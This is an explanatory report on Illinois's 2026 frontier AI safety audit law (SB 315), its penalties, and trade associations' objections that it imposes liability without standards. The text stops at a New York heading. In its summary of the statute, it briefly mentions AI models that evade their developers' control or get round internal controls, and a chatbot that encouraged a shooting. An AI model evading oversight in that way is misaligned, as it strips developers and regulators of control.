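# Trade-association opposition to mandated AI safety audits and the "liability without standards" argument

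## What is the dispute about?

In May 2026 the Illinois General Assembly voted to make the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hire an outside auditor every year to check their safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July, and the first audits are due in 2028. California and New York already had laws requiring the same companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

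The opposition came mainly from trade associations, which companies fund to lobby for their shared interests. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Chamber of Progress and TechNet all objected to the Illinois bill. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that the law will regulate, supported it. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, as CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the three state laws together as "essentially a national framework".

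At a House committee hearing on 26 May, industry groups largely accepted the bill's goals but argued that the audit requirement was premature, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026). The argument's slogan comes from Chamber of Progress, which called the audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

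### Four claims in one slogan

The associations' case against the audits contains four separate claims:

- An audit lets outsiders into sensitive systems, such as unreleased models, security arrangements and trade secrets.
- The auditors are unproven. One opponent told the House committee that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist".
- The auditors would have nothing to audit against. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, complained of a duty to judge safety "without established national standards".
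- Companies face punishment all the same. NetChoice, in a letter asking Pritzker to veto the bill, warned of "millions in penalties" for failing to meet requirements that nobody could meet.

Most of these complaints could be true even if the others were false. Illinois might protect trade secrets well and still have no competent auditors, or have plenty of competent auditors and no agreement on what a safe model is. The complaint about punishment is the exception, because it depends on the complaints about auditors and standards. A fine for skipping an audit would be unfair if no firm could perform the audit, but it would be ordinary enforcement if several firms offered the service.

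Replies to the associations have also tended to answer only one of their claims. The bill's House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, cited small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms as evidence that auditors exist, but this doesn't show that they have an agreed method. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) called the industry argument weak, partly because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. That reply concedes some of the associations' point about the present. The Korea Times opinion piece *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) praised the law but made a similar concession, noting that no licence, registry or disciplinary board exists for the auditors whom Illinois wants companies to hire.

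### Which models and which risks

The audit duty falls on very few companies. It applies only to large frontier developers, which are companies that train frontier models and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. California and New York use the same threshold. Smaller companies that train frontier models must report serious incidents but do not need an auditor.

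The laws are also confined to catastrophic risk, and the Illinois definition is demanding. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things in the course of that incident:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
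- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gave the property threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion and reported a one-off audit duty in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine found no such duty, and according to the NYU centre, New York first passed an audit requirement and then dropped it in negotiations. WTOP also reported Didech's remark that the harms are already real, with "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" as one of his examples. A shooting encouraged by a chatbot would match none of the three kinds of conduct,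 however many people died. Biased hiring software and bad medical advice also fall outside the definition. The audits concern rare, very large disasters, and lawsuits work differently for those than for everyday injuries.

### Audit and evaluation

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might ask a model how to culture a dangerous pathogen and have biologists score the answers, or place it in a simulated company network and record whether it breaks in. An audit is an outsider's check of whether a developer did what a law, or its own plan, requires. In Illinois, each large developer must publish and follow such a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

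Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to holding back any model that scores above a set threshold until engineers add safeguards. An evaluator runs the test. An auditor, who may never query the model, asks for the test records, checks that they predate the release, compares the scores with the threshold and finds out who approved the launch.

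Illinois legislators separated outside evaluation from auditing. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and with each new model it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The annual audit checks compliance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called it relatively modest because the auditor does not judge what the model can do or whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer with a lax threshold could therefore pass, and one that promised almost nothing might pass more easily. The centre's example of a vague commitment is "we may also solicit external expert input", which seems hard to break.

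People on both sides have blurred the line between checking whether a model is safe and checking whether a company kept its written promises. NPR Illinois described the audits as "intended to evaluate catastrophic risks". TechNet objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection is much stronger against the first kind of audit than the second. It still partly applies to the second, because the audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and whether senior staff have real power to enforce a safety plan is a matter of judgement.

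### Three meanings of "standard"

A safety standard specifies what counts as safe enough or which precautions a developer must take. For example, a standard could bar companies from releasing a model that gives useful answers to more than a given share of weapons questions. The Illinois Act contains no such rule. Each developer sets its own thresholds and explains how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice.

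An auditing standard covers how auditors do their work, such as how many records to sample, how far to trust a document the client supplied, and how much evidence to gather before signing. The legislature did address this by requiring auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where it refers to a long-established body of rules. Its meaning in AI safety is much less clear.

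Lawyers also speak of a "standard of care", meaning the caution that the law expects of a reasonable person or company in the circumstances. Nobody writes this standard out in full beforehand, so when an injured person sues for negligence (failure to take reasonable care), a court decides what reasonable care would have involved. Governments sometimes try to raise or clarify the standard. The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the question for AI in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) and cited the White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which proposed "higher standards of care for software in specific high-risk scenarios".

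A person who says there are "no standards" might mean auditing standards, safety standards or standards of care, and the associations have not all made the same complaint. NetChoice wrote that "auditing standards, certifying bodies and compliance methodologies" do not exist. TechNet's demand for national standards is closer to a demand for safety standards. The usual reply is that the auditor only checks the company against its own framework. This partly answers TechNet, since the auditor then has something to audit against. It does not answer NetChoice, because an auditor with a clear framework still needs an agreed method for checking whether the company follows it. If "standards" meant standards of care, the claim would be wrong, because negligence law already applies one to every company, although a developer cannot know exactly what that standard requires until a court has ruled.

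### Two meanings of "liability"

Liability is legal responsibility to pay. A wrongdoer can owe damages to the people it harmed, or a civil penalty to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed.

The Illinois Act adds only civil penalties. A large developer that, for example, skips its audit or departs from its own framework can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue test, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. CBS News reported that legislators also amended the bill to state that it creates no private right of action, meaning a right for private citizens to sue under the statute. Injured people keep any claims they already had under negligence and other law.

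If "all liability" describes what Illinois added, it can only mean civil penalties. Audits could still affect claims for damages, though. NTIA observed that people harmed by AI often cannot prove, or even notice, that an AI system was the cause, and that audits and disclosures can supply the missing information. A developer must publish its audit report, with redactions, so a victim could use a critical report in a lawsuit. The Future Society, an organisation that commented to the agency, worried that companies might instead commission audits to escape liability, which it called "liability-washing".

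A bridge illustrates the terms. The state can publish a code that sets the load a bridge must bear, which is a safety standard. It can send an inspector who follows a manual on where to drill for samples and how to record cracks, and the manual is an auditing standard. If the builder turns the inspector away, the state can impose a fine, called a civil penalty, even if the bridge is sound. Or the state can do none of this and rely on lawsuits after a bridge falls. When injured drivers sue, the court asks what a careful builder would have done, and a builder who fell short of that standard of care pays damages. A state can use both inspection and lawsuits.

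Under the Illinois arrangement, an AI developer writes and publishes its own safety plan and pays an outside auditor to check each year that it followed the plan. The state fines developers that did not, and people who are harmed can still sue under ordinary law. In effect, the trade associations are complaining that developers face fines even though there is no set safety standard and nobody licenses the auditors. Supporters can answer that the developer wrote the plan itself and has had a year and a half's notice to find an auditor. The dispute also involves an older question about how rules set in advance should fit together with liability after the event. NTIA raised that question without trying to settle it.

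### Timeline

Alongside the argument over audits runs another over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

- **22 August 2024:** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calls California's frontier AI bill "premature" and asks Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. He does so the following month.
- **Late 2025:** California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act become law.
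- **December 2025:** An executive order directs the US Department of Justice to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, aimed at state AI laws, as The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) recounts.
- **27 May 2026:** The Illinois House passes SB 315. Pritzker signs it on 6 July.
- **4 June 2026:** A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act becomes public. It would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to the law firm Sheppard, in *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026).
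- **September 2026:** President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies agree a voluntary accord that includes independent external audits, as described in CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.
- **14 October 2026:** Eight state attorneys general each sue OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.
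- **December 2026:** The country still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Pritzker wants the incoming Democratic Congress to build on the state laws without overriding them, while CCIA continues to press for a federal solution.

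## What does the Illinois audit law require, and what penalties does it carry?

SB 315 had been inactive for about a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 11 May 2026 that replaced its entire text with an AI safety law. She filed a second full replacement on 19 May, and two days later the Senate adopted it with some late changes and passed the bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a log of the bill's progress, confirms the floor votes in both chambers and also lists a 12–0 vote in the House Executive Committee on 26 May. It lists no House amendment, so the House voted on the text that became law.

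The General Assembly sent the bill to the governor on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Anthropic's representatives attended the signing ten days later (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The law is now Public Act 104-0538. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) is a different bill, SB 3312, which went back to a Senate committee on 22 May.

The audit clause changed substantially between the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May and the final Act. The second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), of 19 May, introduced all of the changes below.

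| | Amendment of 11 May | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Method | "Best practices" | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with frontier safety experts |
| Conflicts of interest | No rule beyond the word "independent" | No financial interest on either side, and no pay that depends on the result |
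| Security limits on the auditor | None stated | Developer may require on-site review and restrict notes and copies |
| Findings | Any identified noncompliance | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Report given to the state on request | Redacted only where federal law requires | Redacted on several wider grounds |

The amendment gave developers an extra year and more control over what material leaves their premises. Its rules on competence and conflicts of interest made the audit stricter. It also introduced the reference to generally accepted auditing standards, which NetChoice then attacked.

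### Who must comply, and from when

The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group can be required to have an audit. A company whose revenue first exceeds that amount in 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later, at the end of March.

The Act is less clear about models that one company trains and another modifies. The 19 May text stated that the original developer was not responsible for a version made by an unaffiliated company, and that the modifying company could become a frontier developer itself. The final *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), of 21 May, deleted both sentences. A company that heavily retrains another company's model might now argue that it never trained a frontier model, and the Act does not expressly address this.

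Law firms have described the start dates differently, so the dates below come from the Illinois General Assembly's text. A duty with no date of its own begins when the Act takes effect, on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | Who | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk summaries | 1 January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
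| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
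| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying if later |

Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, described most provisions as taking effect in 2027, which matches the law's text. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) dated "many substantive compliance obligations" to 2028, which is correct for the framework and the audit but could mislead readers into thinking that transparency reports can also wait until then. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) described the framework as a duty of frontier developers in general, although only large ones must have one.

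From 2027 a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. A developer without one could have little to summarise in the first year, though in practice California's law already requires safety plans from the same companies.

The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A large developer must "annually retain" an auditor and publish the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The first reports could appear in late 2028 or later.

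### What the framework must address

A frontier AI framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
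- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round its controls.

The word "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. For example, they have to cover outside testing, but the Act does not set a minimum amount.

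The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### What the auditor checks

The audit tests compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. Section 10 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor can check every firm promise in the framework. It also requires the framework to cover all ten subjects, and the developer to publish transparency reports, send the state its summaries of internal-use risk, and avoid false or misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them directly.

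The rule on false statements may require an auditor to do more than review paperwork. If a developer announces that its safeguards reliably block requests for help with nerve agents, but its own test records show frequent failures, the auditor would have to consider whether the announcement was materially false, and would need someone who can interpret the test results. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances does not break the rule.

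The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that regularly brings in such people could qualify. No official approves the developer's choice of firm.

The developer selects and pays the auditor, but it may not make any payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer may also audit it. The Act does not limit how many years in a row one firm can audit the same developer.

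The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require confidentiality, make the auditor work on its premises, and restrict note taking, copying and the removal of documents. The Act refers to "materials" and does not expressly give auditors a right to run their own tests on a model.

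Strict security limits could hamper the audit. The final report must describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which is hard to do properly without taking notes.

The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls, name the people who worked on the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

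### What can "generally accepted auditing standards" mean?

NetChoice focused on the Act's requirement of generally accepted auditing standards. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*, Bos (2026) wrote on the association's behalf that no such standards "currently exist for frontier model safety". Bos added the qualifier "for frontier model safety" to the standards requirement. The Act requires generally accepted auditing standards in one part of the sentence and technical expertise in frontier model safety in another.

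The requirement could refer to the general discipline of auditing: plan the work, stay independent, gather enough evidence, check the client's claims against its records, and document the conclusions. Illinois would then be asking auditors to apply familiar rules to a new subject. The requirement could also refer to an accepted method for auditing frontier AI developers in particular. If no such method existed, developers could not hire an auditor who followed one.

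The general reading fits the text better, partly because the Act deals with AI expertise separately. Courts also tend to prefer a reading that makes a law workable over one that makes it impossible to obey. But general auditing rules do not specify how many test transcripts an auditor should sample, or whether a safety test on an earlier version of a model still counts after months of further training. The answers would have to come from "best practices," a phrase the Act does not define either.

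The Act does not require any state agency to issue an audit method. If the attorney general and a developer disagreed over whether an audit was good enough, a court would have to decide.

Bos also claimed, wrongly, that the bill set no standards for what audits should assess. The audit covers Section 10, and the Act lists what the report must contain. She was right that the bill included no system for certifying auditors.

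Chamber of Progress's phrase "no standards" is therefore only partly accurate. It describes the vague auditing method better than the audit criteria, which are mostly the developer's own framework plus a shorter list of duties set by the state.

### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers most of the Act.

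The developer decides what to redact, without prior approval from any official. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

If the state asks for access to the report, the developer may still apply the same redactions. The Act exempts from public records requests any unredacted copy that reaches the agency or the attorney general, along with the auditor's working papers. Legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some of these documents, perhaps through a lawsuit, but the audit clause does not give the state a right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

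The developer redacts the report after the audit ends, so the auditor cannot check the redactions. The next year's auditor could review them, because the redaction rules are part of Section 10.

### Penalties and the federal alternative

A large frontier developer risks a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document in a form that complies with the Act
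- makes a materially false or misleading statement of the kind that Section 10 prohibits
- fails to have an independent audit that meets the Act's requirements
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bos warned the House committee of penalties of up to $3 million but did not mention the lower limit for a first violation. The Act does not specify how to count violations, such as whether a developer that skips the same test on two models has violated its framework once or twice.

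Besides the attorney general's power to sue, the Act gives the emergency management agency a smaller power. After notice and a hearing, the agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or for leaving false information in it. The statement covers details including the developer's offices, owners and contacts. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

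A critical audit report is not itself a violation. The attorney general would have to show that the developer committed one of the listed violations. The main penalty clause does not apply to auditors or smaller frontier developers, although smaller developers must also report incidents.

Penalties under the Act are capped, members of the public cannot sue under it, and a developer writes most of the promises it can be fined for breaking, so "all liability" describes the law poorly. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, Bos (2026) suggested as a second option that Pritzker use an amendatory veto, which returns a bill with specific changes, to strike only the audit clause. That would have kept the fines for false statements and broken frameworks.

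The associations' complaint is strongest when it concerns penalties for a defective audit. The auditor must follow accepted auditing standards, but the developer pays the penalty if it does not have an audit "as required". A developer could hire a firm in good faith and later face a claim that the firm was not competent, or that its methods were not generally accepted. The Act has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but none for a defective audit. A court could consider the developer's efforts when judging severity, but a careful company still faces a real risk, which clearer rules about auditors would reduce.

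Section 17 contains a safe harbour for developers that follow an equivalent federal standard. The emergency management agency must designate the federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. To qualify, a federal standard must have incident-reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter, address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and require independent third-party audits with equivalent or stricter requirements. The 11 May text did not include the audit condition.

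A developer that chooses this route declares its intention to the agency. It then counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and a breach of the federal standard becomes a breach of the Illinois Act. The safe harbour does not protect it from claims for damages by people it has harmed.

Without a comprehensive federal AI law, the agency has no obvious standard to designate. The voluntary White House accord of September would not qualify, because the Act calls for a federal document that requires audits.

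### Two provisions from a different bill

In its testimony, NetChoice objected to some rules that SB 315 did not contain. Bos told the House committee that the bill prohibited releasing models that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and complained that nobody had defined "unreasonable". She also objected to a definition of child safety risk that included causing "severe emotional distress".

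Neither provision is in the Act; both are in a separate Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. They are also absent from the definitions and developer duties in the SB 315 amendments of 11 and 19 May. The House made no changes, so Pritzker signed the same text that was before its committee on 26 May.

Bos quoted the SB 315 audit clause accurately, including wording that was only a week old, so her testimony seems to combine two bills. The error undermines one of her main arguments, that an auditor could not certify compliance with a "no unreasonable risk" standard, because SB 315 does not require anyone to do so.

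Her complaint about the phrase "meaningful human oversight" does concern the Act. The phrase appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, where it helps identify the disasters a framework must address. It is vague, but no auditor has to certify that a developer's oversight is meaningful.

### A skipped bioweapons test

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue promises in its framework, "we will test every new frontier model for its ability to help create biological weapons before we release it". In 2028 it releases three models. It tests the first two but not the third, because a competitor is about to launch.

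When it releases the third model, the developer must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments for that model. If the report is honest, a careful reader might notice the missing test before any audit begins.

The auditor later compares the framework with the company's records and finds no bioweapons test for the third model. The Act names help with biological weapons as one of its catastrophic risks, so the auditor should report the omission as a material deviation, with an explanation and a recommendation. The auditor might still conclude that the developer substantially complied overall, because it kept its other promises.

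The developer then has 30 days to publish the summary and the redacted report and to send the redacted report to the state. The developer could try to redact the finding on public safety grounds, arguing that criminals would learn which model to misuse. It would have to give a reason for the redaction, and the attorney general would receive the same redacted copy.

The attorney general can choose whether to sue. The state would have to prove that the developer broke its own framework, but not that the model was dangerous or that anybody was hurt. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.05 per cent of the developer's yearly revenue. For later violations, the maximum is $3 million, or 0.15 per cent.

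If the developer falsely stated in its transparency report that it had run all its promised tests, that could count as a second violation, raising the maximum penalty to $4 million. The Act does not expressly allow the attorney general to make the developer run any test it skipped or withdraw the model.

If the developer had never made the promise, its framework would still have to explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the developer could face a penalty for ignoring the subject. But a sentence such as "we review biological risks with experts and conduct tests where appropriate" would probably be enough. The developer could then release the third model without a bioweapons test and face no penalty, and the auditor would have no broken promise to report.

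A developer could also withdraw its promise shortly before a release. The Act appears to allow it to change its framework on Monday, release the untested model on Tuesday, and publish the change and its justification within 30 days of making it.

Under SB 3261, by contrast, releasing an untested model could be a violation even if the developer had never promised to test it. The bill would require each large developer to write a plan that, if successfully implemented, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and it would prohibit releasing a model that posed such a risk. Auditors would also have to report any part of the plan that was too unclear to check. But a court would have to decide how much risk is unreasonable. Bos raised this problem when she asked whether a 0.1 per cent chance would be acceptable, or 0.01 per cent.

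## What have the trade associations argued, and for whom do they speak?

The trade associations made most of their written case against SB 315 in the two weeks after the Senate vote of 21 May 2026. The Consumer Technology Association (2026), which runs the CES electronics show, wrote to Edly-Allen on 22 May about a package of AI bills that included SB 315. On 26 May Bos submitted NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) to the House committee, and a week later she reused much of it in NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026). CCIA (2026) sent the governor its own veto request on 5 June.

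Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, had already objected in the Senate. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) gave a Senate subcommittee the view of the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members sell software to other businesses. She testified on 9 April, a month before SB 315 became an AI bill, so she was discussing audits in general.

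| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Too few qualified auditors, or none | NetChoice, CCIA, Consumer Technology Association, BSA |
| No agreed standards or certification for auditors | NetChoice, CCIA, Consumer Technology Association, TechNet, BSA |
| Duties too vague or subjective to audit | NetChoice (in its testimony), TechNet |
| Cost, lost investment or relocation | NetChoice, CCIA (briefly), Consumer Technology Association, American Innovators Network |
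| No clear rule for models that others modify | Consumer Technology Association, American Innovators Network |
| Exposure of sensitive systems | BSA |

Chamber of Progress also called the audit requirement premature, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

### Auditors and standards

NetChoice went furthest, with Bos writing that a developer would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk a penalty. She called this a more basic problem than a market needing time to grow. But she accepted that competent firms could "eventually emerge", so her main objection is that the Act sets up no process for writing an audit method or certifying auditors.

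The Consumer Technology Association made a narrower argument, that there were not yet enough qualified auditors and there was no agreement on which standards they should follow. Pensyl said that AI auditing, unlike accounting, has no professional body that certifies practitioners, so auditors "may vary greatly" in quality and their audits may be inconsistent.

These claims need different answers. One competent firm willing to do the work would disprove the claim that auditors do not exist. A handful of firms might satisfy the Consumer Technology Association, because the Act covers so few developers. Pensyl's concern could remain even with many auditors, since firms using different methods could reach different conclusions about the same developer.

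The letters offer little evidence on any of this. NetChoice, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association named no auditing firm and cited no survey of the market, and Pensyl relied on an earlier BSA paper. NetChoice and CCIA also used some of the same wording. Both wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" existed for these audits, then listed missing certification standards, licensing structures and oversight mechanisms in the same order. Associations often work from a common draft, and the claim may still be true, but the two letters should count as one assessment of the market.

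On 13 May, Senator John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, objected that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. The legislature responded with the rules on competence and independence, which satisfied some Republicans. NetChoice then raised the opposite concern, that nobody could meet those rules.

### Vague duties

NetChoice argued in its testimony that even a qualified auditor could not check compliance with undefined terms. Two of its three examples came from a different bill, SB 3261. The veto request of 2 June omits that passage. Bos argued there instead that SB 315 "goes materially further" than the California and New York laws.

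That left TechNet's complaint about "highly subjective determinations" as the main claim of this kind. Financial auditors also make subjective judgements, but they have detailed professional rules to guide them.

NetChoice and CCIA also warned that the audits might achieve nothing. Bos called them "theater", and CCIA feared "process for process's sake". This warning is in tension with the claim that the audits are impossible, since an empty formality should be easy to complete. Both complaints can be true only because the Act leaves open the possibility of a penalty for a defective audit.

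### Cost and relocation

NetChoice argued that paying auditors would take money away from AI capabilities or safety research. It also argued that investors would value Illinois companies less because compliance costs would be unpredictable, that researchers would leave for states with clearer rules, and that startups would suffer most. Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, also raised the burden on startups with few or no lawyers, and called the audits an "expensive requirement".

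None of the letters estimates what an audit would cost. The startup argument also fits the audit clause badly, because the clause applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford a lawyer. Kudon replied that "$500 million dollars in revenue is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, so the fixed threshold could catch more companies each year. He may be right that more companies will cross it, but a company that does is no longer the kind of startup he described.

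The relocation argument assumes that a developer could escape the law by leaving Illinois, but moving an office to Indiana would not obviously help. Capitol News Illinois named OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta as companies the bill would regulate, and the first two have their headquarters in San Francisco. Illinois could still lose some jobs if companies took the law as a sign of further regulation, though NetChoice gave no example of a company planning to move.

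The Consumer Technology Association warned that SB 315 and similar bills "would likely lower Illinois' ranking" in its U.S. Innovation Scorecard, which the association compiles itself. It also asked Illinois to wait until California and New York had put their laws into effect and legislators could see the results.

### Models that others modify

The Consumer Technology Association also complained that the bill "does not clearly address liability when downstream users modify AI models". A downstream user is a company or person that builds on an existing model, for example by training it further on medical records. The complaint was accurate, because the Senate had deleted the sentences on modified models one day earlier.

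Kudon said that small companies adapting other people's models, including open-source ones, could fall within the definition of a frontier developer. The Act adds the computing power used in later fine-tuning to that used in the original training run, so a startup and the state could disagree over whether the original developer's computing power counts toward the startup's total. The startup would not need an audit, but it could still owe the duties that apply to every frontier developer.

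The association also says in its letter that the bill has no clear safe harbour, which is true in practice as long as no federal standard qualifies.

### Exposure of sensitive systems

Of these groups, only BSA stressed the dangers of giving auditors access. Pensyl warned that auditors may see trade secrets, may need consumers' personal information, and may create a security risk if they can access the AI system itself.

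Pensyl's main subject was AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Auditing such a system for bias may require large sets of personal records, while checking whether a developer ran the weapons tests it promised mostly requires internal documents. She preferred internal checks, such as risk management programmes and impact assessments, in which a company records a system's possible harms and its steps to reduce them.

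The May and June letters leave this claim out, possibly because the amendment of 19 May had already added security limits on auditors.

### The same argument in Massachusetts

Within weeks, Massachusetts bill H 5227 repeated the Illinois clause's wording on auditing standards and demonstrated competence. Its Section 106 would have required large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. On 1 July CCIA (2026) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) wrote to a joint legislative committee to oppose it. They reused most of CCIA's letter to Pritzker, including its advice to study the feasibility of audits first, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do.

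By 7 July the proposal had become Amendment 166 to House Bill 5562, an economic development bill, and CCIA (2026) and SIIA made the same case in letters to the chair of the House Committee on Ways and Means. Both associations added that the burden would fall hardest on small businesses and startups. As in Illinois, the audit duty in both texts applied only to large frontier developers.

The timing argument was much stronger in Massachusetts, where audits would have begun on 1 January 2027, less than six months after the letters, whereas Illinois gave developers until 2028. CCIA barely used this difference, and its letters to the two states describe the problem in nearly identical terms. The Massachusetts example also gives the associations a reason to fight a clause that few companies must obey, since other legislatures can copy it and shorten the deadline.

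### Earlier bills in California

California's SB 1047 of 2024 combined an audit mandate with a duty of care, which the associations now discuss separately. It would have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and made developers take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including mass casualties and very large losses. OpenAI opposed the bill and asked for federal rules instead. After amendments, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

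Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires less and does not ban any model as too risky. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passing it.

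CCIA nevertheless joined a coalition letter against SB 53. In its October 2025 account it made three complaints:

- The law focuses on large developers although small ones can also build risky models.
- It does not state that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model.
- It makes developers justify what they redact, when it could simply exempt trade secrets and security details from disclosure.

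The complaint about small developers fits poorly with CCIA's later letters. In 2025 CCIA objected that California had overlooked the risks from small developers, and in July 2026 it objected that Massachusetts would burden them.

### New York's RAISE Act

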